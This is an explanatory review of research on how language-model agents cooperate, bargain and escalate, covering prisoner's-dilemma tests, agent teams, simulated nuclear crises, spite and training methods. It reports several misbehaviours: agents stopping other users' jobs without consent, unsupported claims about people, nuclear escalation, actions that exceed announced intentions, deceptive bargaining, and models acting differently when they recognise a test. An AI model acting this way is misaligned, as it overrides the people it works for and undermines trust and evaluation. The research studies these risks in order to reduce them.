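Such tests were hard to write at first. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, asked paid workers and a language model to write everyday scenarios with the structure of classic games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Only 136 of the model's 400 prisoner's dilemmas were good enough to keep. The scenarios were also hard to judge, and up to 85% of flawed ones passed as correct. Larger versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions tended to choose options that looked cooperative,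 while other models' choices changed little with size. But whether a choice is actually cooperative depends on the incentives, so several later studies state the payoffs outright or calculate them with software.

### One sentence can end cooperation

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose L (cooperate) or R (defect). Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The researchers left the words "cooperate" and "defect" out of the prompt. They told the models that their final reward was their total points over all rounds, but didn't tell them to beat anyone.

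The researchers asked each model for its choice 50 times in the first round and 50 times after each possible outcome of the previous round. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Four always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini did so 41 times out of 50.

The models differed more in how they responded to a defection. GPT-4o defected after anything except mutual cooperation. If two copies followed that rule and one defected by mistake, they would never cooperate again, and each would get 1 point a round instead of 3. Claude defected after being exploited but cooperated after exploiting the other player. After a mistake, two copies of Claude would take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points a round. Llama cooperated about a quarter of the time after being exploited, which gives cooperation a chance to resume.

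Forgiveness can also make a model easy to exploit. Claude returned to cooperation after mutual defection, so an opponent that always defected would get 5 points, then 1, then 5 again. In an endless game, that averages 3 points a round, the same as cooperating. But if each round has a 50% chance of being the last, always defecting earns the opponent about 7.3 points on average and always cooperating only 6, because the first 5 points come immediately. Claude kept the same strategy when told the chance of the game ending, whether that chance was 1% or 50%.

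When the researchers said there would be exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last one, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. The other four models cooperated throughout.

The most worrying result came from adding "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt, which made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost every time. The original prompt had already made total points the reward, and two players that always defect get a third as many points as two that always cooperate, so the added instruction made these models worse at pursuing their own interests. GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated some of the time under this instruction. When told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five models switched to defection, and only GPT-5 and Llama showed some hesitation in the first round.

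Telling an AI negotiator to get the best result for its owner may therefore make it more aggressive than the owner's interests require. The prompt asked for a single letter and no explanation, so the effect could be weaker when a model can reason before it answers.

### Selfish instructions in large groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models more room to plan by having each one describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a computer program. They told the models to be either cooperative (with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial") or selfish (with words such as "opportunistic" or "self-interested"). Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 programs in total for three games, using little reasoning to keep costs down.

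In the first game, each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, which the game doubles and divides equally among all players. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2 units; if nobody does, each gets 1. But in a group of 64, a player who contributes gets back only 2/64 of a unit from their own contribution. In the second game, the group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute. In the third, players harvest a shared stock, which disappears for good if everyone takes the maximum in the first round. The programs could see how many players had cooperated in the previous round but couldn't communicate or tell the players apart.

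No model did best in every game. With selfish instructions, GPT-5.4 Mini's programs came close to the worst possible total in the first game, while Gemini's still did well. But Gemini's programs did badly at harvesting in large groups, achieving only half of the possible welfare even when all 64 players had cooperative instructions.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users who did better. The table shows where the population ended up after about 2,000 rounds of copying. A welfare score of 0% is the worst possible total for the group and 100% is the best.

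| Game | Users choosing cooperation, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Users choosing cooperation, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pot | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Cooperation survives better in small groups partly because some of them happen to contain only cooperative programs. These programs can do so well together that other users copy them. A group of 64 almost always includes a program that exploits the cooperators.

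Cooperation collapsed in large groups because of the users' choices as well as the models' dispositions. All three models cooperated much more when told to, but users who gave selfish instructions did better, and others copied them. A developer could therefore build a model that cooperates reliably on request and still see little cooperation once users compete. However, the simulation leaves out reputations and agreements, and the most powerful AIs may be few enough to identify one another, so their situation could be closer to that of the groups of four.

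### Separate agents for separate people

In ordinary use, people often give an agent a task without telling it whether to be selfish or cooperative. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this situation in 77 scenarios with up to five models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Qwen3.8-max. Each agent in a team received its own user's request and could message the other agents. The study compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users.

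In one set of scenarios, between four and sixteen researchers share an overnight budget for running AI jobs. One group's jobs need 288 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), but its budget is 100 million. The agents have to work out which jobs matter most from the deadlines and consequences the researchers mention. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while an Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

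Many agents did nothing. Among agents running GPT-5.6-sol, one of the two GPT-5.6 versions, 82% took some action in teams of four, but only 25% did in teams of sixteen. Some agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, so a test that measured only total value would favour the more aggressive agents.

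Clashing interests explain only some of the teams' problems. In another environment, agents book urgent patients into a full clinic by moving someone else's routine appointment. When the details of each case arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded 57% of the time and the coordinator 93%. When all the details arrived in one call, the rates were 93% and 97%, so most of the gap came from the details being spread over several calls.

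By contrast, when Opus 5 teams failed an urgent patient in the scattered cases, the agent handling the booking had all the facts by its last action 57% of the time. It often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The agents were evidently capable of doing much better, since three short instructions, including one to insist on a same-day visit, raised the teams' success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator, which didn't get those instructions, succeeded 84.3% of the time.

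Messaging didn't always help, either. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5% of the time when they could message each other, and 81% when they couldn't but could still read shared patient notes.

A third environment comes closer to bargaining over money. Groups order food with a spending cap or split the cost of lodging, and one user makes a particular request, such as paying more than an even share so that others can pay less. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the teams did. Someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that completed the order or booking, but that agent had it in view when completing the task in only 47–67% of cases. An AI judge also found that agents made unsupported claims about a person in 58% of Opus 5 team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 team runs, although Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

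A coordinator knows everything the users have said and doesn't need to trust anyone's promises, so it avoids two of the main causes of conflict. The gap between teams and coordinators is still a poor measure of how likely AIs are to fight, because so much of it comes from missed messages and inaction. The unauthorised interference and invented claims are more relevant, because both would make it harder for AIs to trust each other in a serious dispute.

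Agents can also fail because they think alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. The average for the model Sol rose from 6 jobs to 7.25 when each agent in a group was given a different number, and fell to about 5.1 when all nine were given the same number. The total number of agents requesting the main resource was almost the same in both cases, but different numbers spread the requests more evenly across groups. Two copies of one AI could have a similar problem if each decides, for the same reasons, that the other will probably give way.

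### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a set of war games, called Project Kahn, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

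The scenarios gave the models strong reasons not to back down. In some, weakness could cause allies to defect or a regime to fall. In others, a rising power had an opportunity that might not come again. The models also received descriptions of the leaders they were playing, one of whom was unpredictable and tolerant of risk.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's smaller attacks or threats into all-out war. Claude often threatened all-out nuclear war but never started one.

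The models' options included eight ways to give ground, from a minimal concession to surrender, but no model used any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

After a player threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. When Claude played itself, both sides had a strong record of following through, yet they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. That was a single game, but it fits the earlier argument that being able to make credible threats can increase the risk of conflict.

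A good reputation could also mislead. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through as a reason to expect a conventional attack, just before GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn, which an accident made larger.

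#### What a deadline changes

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Claude did worse with deadlines, winning two of six games compared with all six of its open-ended ones.

A fast takeoff would create many deadlines, such as the last weeks before a rival's AI becomes unbeatable. In all of Payne's games about a shift in power, models argued for acting before the balance changed. A model that seems peaceful in a test without a deadline could behave very differently in such a crisis.

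The experiment can't show how much of the change came from the deadlines themselves. Payne built them into particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may have contributed. A better test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

The lack of concessions is also less alarming given that every game produced a winner and a loser, so a player that gave ground moved closer to defeat. In the earlier dispute over computing power, both AIs could do better by sharing the 100 units than by fighting, so refusing to concede there would be much stronger evidence that a model bargains badly. The war games do show that models can escalate a long way when the scenario rewards it, and that their general training to be helpful and harmless doesn't reliably stop them.

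### Attitudes to decision theory

An AI's behaviour may also depend on how it reasons about agents similar to itself. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma once, against a near-copy that it thinks is 90% likely to make the same choice. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An AI that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's, so it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, and it cooperates. Causal decision theory counts only what the AI's choice would cause. Since the AI can't affect the copy's choice, and defecting gets it more points whatever the copy does, this theory tells it to defect.

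With these payoffs, an AI that follows evidential decision theory will cooperate if it thinks the other player is more than 5/7 (about 71%) likely to make the same choice as it does. A likelihood that high is plausible for two copies of one model but less plausible for AIs from rival developers.

A model's high score on decision theory questions doesn't show which theory it favours. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset that tests both skill and attitudes. They found that attitudes varied widely between models, and that more capable models tended to be more favourable to evidential decision theory.

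If that pattern continues, future AIs may find it easier to cooperate with their copies. But the models compared differ in many ways besides capability, so greater capability may not be the cause. A model's answers to philosophical questions may also differ from what it does in a negotiation. Adding one sentence moved the models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma from steady cooperation to steady defection, which suggests that instructions can easily outweigh whatever theory a model's answers favor.

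### Tests for safe Pareto improvements

None of these studies tests whether models would rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). The Center on Long-Term Risk is developing such tests as the first part of the 2026 agenda. DiGiovanni divides the possible failures into bad behaviour and bad reasoning.

One behavioural failure is making or recommending a commitment that could prevent the use of SPIs later, even when a user asks for that commitment. For example, a model might help a developer lock a successor into demanding 60 of 100 units without mentioning that the developer could first arrange a less destructive fallback. The other is failing to suggest an SPI when one would clearly help.

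The reasoning failures are more varied:

- A model misunderstands what an SPI is, even with a definition in front of it. It might say that an even split always qualifies.
- It rejects SPIs because of a clear mistake about other parties' incentives.
- It is overconfident about questions on which experts disagree, such as whether rivals need to see foreknowledge independence.
- It makes a high-stakes decision without looking into SPIs or similar options, despite having a good reason, enough time and the right tools.

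An AI can have good reasons for turning down an SPI, so a refusal alone doesn't count as a failure. The centre wants examples that are unambiguously bad. It also prefers to target narrow mistakes because broader changes to a model's bargaining behaviour could have large, harmful side effects.

The tests will start as conversations with a model. Later versions will have AI agents negotiate through subagents, and then place them in more complex environments, possibly including Project Kahn. The centre also plans to test whether simple remedies work, such as giving the model a good explanation of SPIs before it decides. It would share the results with safety teams at AI companies.

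The Center on Long-Term Risk reported in its summer update that it had posted a brief account of its first tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. The update doesn't include failure rates. *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning*, a guide for people who want to help with this testing, covers how to run the first tests, what to try next and which failures are clear enough to count.

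DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of prompts about high-stakes bargaining. If a model failed on one prompt in 200, researchers would need to try about 600 typical prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. They could find examples faster by testing the situations most likely to cause failures, but those examples wouldn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

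## Do results on current models predict later ones?

Developers replace their models every few months, so tests of how today's models bargain will help prevent later conflicts only if something from them applies to the models' successors. There are reasons to doubt that this is true of the most popular tests, which use classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that such experiments can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world.

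### Four objections to games

Tilli relies on research from 2023 to 2025. Models have since become better at pursuing goals, which weakens some of her objections and strengthens others.

One objection is that the games are too simple. A model that cooperates when it has two labelled options may act differently when it has to find its own options. But in complex scenarios, a failure to cooperate may only mean that the model reasoned badly.

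Simple games can still help predict how models perform on more realistic work. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 models play six games and then analyse scientific data in teams with a shared budget (*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*). In one game, each of ten players chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort. If everyone chooses 10, each earns 10, but if one player chooses 0 instead, the other nine lose 10 each. Models that chose high effort in this game wrote more accurate scientific reports, even after the researchers controlled for general ability.

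However, the agents in a science team want the same thing, and none of them gains by threatening another. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and concluded that cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and making modest demands in bargaining are separate traits. A game that predicts teamwork well could therefore be useless for predicting a standoff.

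Tilli also objects that models' answers shift with details that shouldn't matter, and they still do. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, a January 2026 study of 12,000 pairings, found that multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number changes how often models cooperate, even though it doesn't change the best strategy. The size of the change depends on the model and the language. This is a problem for conflict research, which has to use small stakes to learn about enormous ones.

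A related worry is that models have read about the classic games in training. Researchers can avoid this by inventing new games. For example, *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses newly generated payoff tables, so a model has to work out each game from scratch.

Third, models may cooperate only because they are bad at pursuing their own interests, and they might stop as they get better at it. This explanation looks less convincing for 2026 models in general. Affonso found that they come close to the theoretical ideal in competitive games, and that some also exploit the end of a cooperative game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first of ten rounds and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth.

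Other models may cooperate out of habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies another game about paying to avoid a shared disaster. Most models contributed about their fair share at every level of risk, even when there was no risk and they had nothing to gain. When all the players are copies of one model, a fixed habit like this can look the same as a careful response to the stakes.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round of Affonso's games. It may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may have failed to reason backwards from the end of the game, and Affonso's experiment can't distinguish the two. The difference matters for predicting later models, because more skilled ones could still value cooperation but probably wouldn't make the same oversight.

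Finally, models may behave differently when they recognise a test, as several studies that Tilli cites suggest. This problem has probably grown, since more capable models should be better at noticing when a situation is artificial. A nuclear crisis described in a prompt is easy to recognise as artificial.

### Measuring one property at a time

Tilli proposes breaking cooperation down into separate properties of agents. Researchers would study how each property affects interactions between agents, and separately measure how much of it a given agent has. They could test one property with many different tasks, including some that look like ordinary work and so are harder to recognise as tests.

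The foundation lists 27 properties, including spite, credibility, exploitability and a tendency to search for changes that benefit everyone. It doesn't label them good or bad, because that depends on the agent's situation and other properties.

A high cooperation score can be a misleading guide to later models if the agent that earned it is easy to exploit. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out in its call for proposals that few people would deploy an agent that always cooperates, because others could take advantage of it. The AIs that end up bargaining over large stakes are therefore unlikely to resemble such an agent.

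*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* defines exploitability, for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to the best reply to the other's strategy. In rock-paper-scissors for one point a round, someone who always plays rock against a random opponent breaks even on average. But the pair's exploitability is 1, because the opponent could win every round by switching to paper.

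Showing that a property of models affects outcomes is harder than measuring the property. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compares how pairs of models represent the same text internally. In a game about contributing to a public good, players' earnings rose by about 30–35% as similarity went from 0 to 1. But similar models may also share a developer or training data, so the similarity itself may not be what raised earnings. To test this, researchers would have to change the similarity and keep everything else the same.

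### Spite, from definition to prediction

Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's plan for this kind of testing, defines spite as a preference to frustrate other agents' preferences. Vengefulness is spite towards agents that the system believes have wronged it. Either counts as a preference only if it guides the system's choices across a wide range of situations, including ones unlike those in its training.

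To measure spite, let *s* be the loss to a model, in its own units, from each unit another agent holds. In the earlier example of two spiteful AIs, *s* was one half. A simple test could give the model 60 units and another agent 40, then let the model give up 5 of its own units to destroy some of the other's. The model should do this only if *s* times the number of units destroyed is more than 5. If it gives up 5 units to destroy 30 but not to destroy 20, *s* is between 5/30 and 5/20, or about 0.17 to 0.25.

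The test has to rule out other motives. If the other agent never learns what happened and the two never meet again, the model can't be trying to deter anyone. It also can't be trying to even things out, because the other agent already has less. Repeating the test with an agent that has just broken a promise would measure vengefulness.

The result predicts how the model will act in the dispute over 100 units of computing power, in which each side expects 30 units from a fight. To a spiteful model, a peaceful share of *x* units is worth *x* − *s*(100 − *x*), and a fight is worth 30 − 30*s*. The model should accept a share only if it is at least (30 + 70*s*) ÷ (1 + *s*), which is between 36 and 38 units here. It should refuse an offer of 34, which a model without spite would take, and accept 40. If it accepts 34, the measurement doesn't predict even the same model's behavior on a new task.

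Researchers could then train copies of the model to have different amounts of spite and see whether the more spiteful copies fight more often. Tilli thinks simulated conflicts are useful for checking predictions like this, rather than for producing a score on their own. Taylor suggests further checks, such as whether different tests of spite give similar results, which test best predicts behaviour in new situations, and whether a small change in wording alters the result.

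This approach could still fail. Spite might not be a single trait, so a model could be spiteful over money but not over territory. The list of properties might leave out something important or define it badly, and Tilli wonders whether that would make earlier results obsolete. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a conference version of the argument, emphasises that some properties appear only in relation to other agents. A model might be harmless with most agents but hostile to one that behaves just like it.

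The most serious problem is that many of current models' tendencies come from training them to be helpful and harmless. Tilli thinks those tendencies are weak evidence about agents trained for other purposes. Even if all of today's chatbots had an *s* of zero, that wouldn't be very reassuring about a future trading agent rewarded for beating its rivals.

### Doubts at the Center on Long-Term Risk

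Taylor's agenda is undated but probably from 2024. In a review of the Center on Long-Term Risk's work in 2023, Clifton planned to write an empirical agenda in early 2024, and the centre referred to the published agenda when it advertised its 2025 summer fellowship.

According to the agenda, the centre wants to predict what AIs will do in a conflict between powerful systems, but it can't simulate such a conflict realistically enough to check its predictions, and it may never be able to. Researchers can instead test how well their measurements predict behaviour in situations they can create. Taylor is fairly uncertain whether work on contemporary models will produce methods or insights that transfer to later ones.

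Taylor is "more bullish" about what researchers will learn by doing the work. They would get better at defining properties precisely, designing measurements and running experiments on language models. These skills would prepare them for opportunities nobody can foresee yet. The agenda therefore advises against spending long on work that doesn't build them, such as finding the best prompt for a current model. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* calls most of that year's research "capacity-building".

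The Center on Long-Term Risk has since shifted its emphasis from measuring dangerous traits to understanding how they emerge and steering them. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains that the centre has no access to the future systems it worries about and sees no single path to catastrophe as especially likely, so it wants insights that would be useful in many scenarios.

### Four things that might transfer

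A test can produce a score, a method others can reuse, a finding about how training causes a trait, and more skilled researchers. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each would remain useful for later models.

| | New generation of models | New way of training them | Powerful AI arrives soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | Poorly for propensities, better for strategic skill | Poorly | Useful for the models tested and perhaps their successors |
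| **Test method** | Well, with fresh scenarios | Fairly well | Well, if developers are ready to run it |
| **Causal finding about training** | Fairly well | Uncertain | Well, if developers can still change their training |
| **Researchers' skill** | Well | Fairly well | Well, but there is little time to train new people |

Affonso's results show that a model's score can quickly become a poor guide to its successors. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Size matters too, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. But size is unlikely to explain all of the change, because the Mini and Flash comparisons are each between models of the same tier. Scores for coordination and strategic depth varied much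 less across the 25 models.

A causal finding should stay useful longer than a test score, because it explains how a trait arises, which developers can act on. In 2025, for example, the Center on Long-Term Risk investigated whether training models on games with a fixed total payoff makes them spiteful in other settings. If it does, developers could avoid that kind of training in later models.

Even so, a new training method could undermine such a finding. The centre's persona agenda proposes that an AI assistant's character mostly recombines characters the model learned from its original training text. A footnote adds that this is less likely to hold when developers train a model with rewards for answers that a computer can check, which companies now do a lot. A finding that depends on the older kind of training may therefore already apply less well to new models.

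Research skill is lost when the people who have it leave. Taylor became the centre's research director in January 2025 and left that August. AI assistants may also take over much of the work of running experiments, so knowing which traits to measure and what would count as evidence will probably stay useful longer.

Scores and causal findings from current models are more likely to hold for powerful AI if it arrives soon, because fewer model generations will separate the two. If a finding has an 80% chance of holding through each new generation, it has a 64% chance of holding through two and an 11% chance of holding through ten. However, a fast takeoff could produce many generations in a few weeks, with AIs inventing new ways to train their successors. Findings on current models would then apply to the AIs at the start of takeoff but perhaps not to those at the end. This is a reason to focus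 on the commitments that the first powerful AIs might make, since later ones could inherit them.

### Registering predictions in advance

Researchers could learn more about transfer by measuring one generation of models, publishing exact predictions for the next two, and checking them as those models come out. Here is how such a study might work:

1. Researchers measure a few properties, such as spite and exploitability, in models from several developers. They also train small models in different ways to see what causes each property.
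2. Before the next generation appears, they register predictions about its scores, its behaviour in unfamiliar negotiations, and the effect of repeating the same training on newer models.
3. They test models of the same tier in each of the next two generations, using new scenarios that nobody has published.
4. They compare their errors with those of simple rules, such as assuming that nothing will change.

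The simple rules are important because a prediction can be accurate without improving on them. The four most capable Claude models that Affonso tested all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, so anyone could have predicted the later ones by assuming no change. Assuming no change from the previous model would have missed Gemini 3 Flash by 28 percentage points and GPT-5 Mini by 32. Continuing the trend from the previous two models would have missed by only 8 and 20 points. This pattern comes from two cases and was found after the fact, so researchers should choose their rules before they see the results.

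If measured properties predicted behaviour in new negotiations better than the simple rules, and still did two model generations later, property-based testing would deserve much more funding. If the causal findings held up but these predictions did not, researchers should spend less time scoring each new model and more on training experiments. Neither result would show how AIs behave when they can destroy each other, though a method that fails in low-stakes tests is unlikely to work there.

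Affonso designed the 38 games so that others could rerun them on new models, which would provide part of this study. The published comparison covers models that were already available, so it measures how much they changed, not how well anyone could have predicted the change. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full version with registered predictions. Two more generations of models could take a year or longer, so researchers who expect a fast takeoff soon have a reason to register their predictions now.

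## Can cooperative behaviour be trained in so that it lasts?

If training could make AIs less prone to conflict, developers would not have to predict how each new model will bargain. Researchers can already change how a model plays a particular game. It is much less clear whether such a change carries over to disputes unlike those in training, or to later models.

### Learning from examples

In supervised fine-tuning, people or AIs write example situations with good responses. A program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make such responses more likely. An example might describe the dispute over 100 units of computing power and show an AI checking what its rival has done before locking in a demand. Researchers can also calculate the examples, as in *LLMs as Machini Moralis*, which uses payoffs from economic games to teach models chosen social or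 moral preferences, so nobody has to rate the models' answers.

A model may learn the rules of a negotiation without getting much better at it. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), models negotiated with copies of themselves and then trained on a selection of those games. Before training, 14% of the partly competitive games and 56% of the cooperative ones were ruined by errors. After training, both figures were below 1%. But the models' bargaining didn't improve in the same way with human partners. Only 49% of the partly competitive games with people, and 38% of the cooperative ones, ended in a deal that neither side could improve on without making the other worse off.

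In reinforcement learning, a model tries its own responses, and the ones that earn more reward become more likely. This can work against earlier training on examples. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that training on examples made models selective about deals, while later reinforcement learning pushed them to close deals. A developer could therefore train an AI to be patient and then remove that patience with later training.

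### Why rewarding relative success selects for spite

Suppose an AI can either work or sabotage its rival, with these results:

| | AI's units | Rival's units | AI's units minus rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Sabotage | 7 | 2 | 5 |

An AI rewarded for its own units learns to work, but one rewarded for its own units minus its rival's learns sabotage, even though sabotage leaves it with 3 fewer units than working would. This happens because lowering the rival's total by one raises the reward as much as gaining a unit does. Harming others is then a simple rule that scores well in many tasks, and the AI may come to value it for its own sake.

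With this reward, the AI in the dispute over computing power would rather fight than accept less than an even split, as it would with the strongest spite in the earlier example.

The incentive to sabotage weakens as the number of rivals grows. If the reward compares the AI with the average of its rivals, sabotaging one of them lowers that average by 8 units divided by the number of rivals. The AI loses 3 units by sabotaging, so sabotage raises its reward when there are one or two rivals but not when there are three. Contests between a few AIs are therefore the most worrying.

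Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, recommend judging interacting models by absolute performance, replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and filtering out data that could teach spite. An AI might also learn spite as a useful commitment, since rivals give way to an agent known to fight at a loss, or copy it from vengeful people. Training can also fail to correct excessive punishment. If AIs learn to punish any betrayal forever, and therefore never betray each other, the punishment never happens in training, so they don't learn that it is too harsh.

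### Greed without relative rewards

Avoiding relative rewards isn't enough to produce cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models to maximise their own rewards in three two-player games against copies of themselves, and all the models became greedy.

In one game, two players divide ten coins each round. The player with the better hand in rock-paper-scissors values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each sees only its own hand, but they can exchange messages before saying how many coins they want. If the player who values the coins more always gets them all, each player averages 50 points a round. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each and average (50 + 5) ÷ 2 = 27.5 points.

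| Training method | Average against a copy | Average against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for own points | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward for both players' points | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Rewarding the agents for both players' points made them excellent partners for each other, but easy to exploit. Advantage Alignment gives up some of the gains from cooperation to make agents harder to exploit. It rewards an agent for its own points and adds a term that rewards helping its partner when the agent has been doing better than expected, and hurting its partner when it has been doing worse. Suppose an agent has recently done 2 points worse than expected and now takes an action that leaves its partner 3 points worse off. Ignoring weights and discounting, the extra term is (−2) × (−3) = 6, so training reinforces that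 action.

Advantage Alignment teaches agents something close to tit-for-tat. New agents trained to do as well as possible against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate with it. But new agents trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to use little reasoning, learned to exploit it, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock.

Rewarding an agent for hurting a partner after bad results could also teach vengefulness. In one sample game, the trained agent punished a greedy move and later went back to cooperating, which is a good sign. But the experiments didn't test whether the agents had come to value punishment for its own sake.

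The method isn't yet reliable. In two of eight training runs on Qwen 2.5, the model ended up behaving greedily. All three runs on another model, Olmo 3, broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text, though Piche and colleagues had not adjusted the settings for that model.

Training with more varied partners might make such special methods unnecessary. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents trained with diverse partners learn to adapt to each one during a game. Adapting makes them open to extortion, and when two agents try to extort each other, they push each other towards cooperation. The partners probably have to differ a lot, since Piche and colleagues found that, without the extra term, practising against older versions of the same agent didn't prevent greed.

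### Giving a model a surrogate goal

A surrogate goal requires an AI to respond to a harmless threat exactly as it would to a comparable real one. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to get language models to do this in 101 scenarios. They sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario to see whether it gave in equally often to both kinds of threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spend money on spreading rumours about him or, in the surrogate version, to burn the same amount of its own money.

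The researchers compared four methods. The first two were a simple prompt and fine-tuning. The third was a three-step procedure in which the model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, translates any such threat into the corresponding ordinary one, and answers the translated message in a fresh conversation. That conversation doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model can't take the threat less seriously on the grounds that nobody would be harmed. In the fourth method, they fine-tuned a model for the translation step.

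Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure worked about equally well, and both did much better than the prompt. The procedure had fewer side effects. In situations that involved burning money but no threat, it changed models' choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. Neither noticeably reduced general ability.

The results are encouraging for a first attempt, but the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5 in April 2024. That model also refused so many translations that only 55 scenarios were usable for the three-step procedure. The AIs could only give in or refuse, while a real target might call the police, bargain or retaliate. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as baking pineapple pizzas, until the researchers told them not to.

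The procedure is also separate from the model's own dispositions. A developer can add it to a new model without retraining, but anyone who removes the surrounding software also removes the surrogate goal. An AI that designs its own successor would have to choose to include the procedure.

### Does training carry over to new situations?

Maxime Riché of the Center on Long-Term Risk has tested this directly for bargaining. Taylor's agenda, written while the work was under way, describes three experiments. The first trains a model to be selfish where selfishness means betrayal, then tests it where self-interest may favour cooperation. The second trains a model to be spiteful in simple versions of the prisoner's dilemma, then tests it in other settings. The third trains a model to help a spiteful user, then removes the user. No results appear to be public. Riché's 2026 publications listed by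 the Center deal more generally with how traits spread during training.

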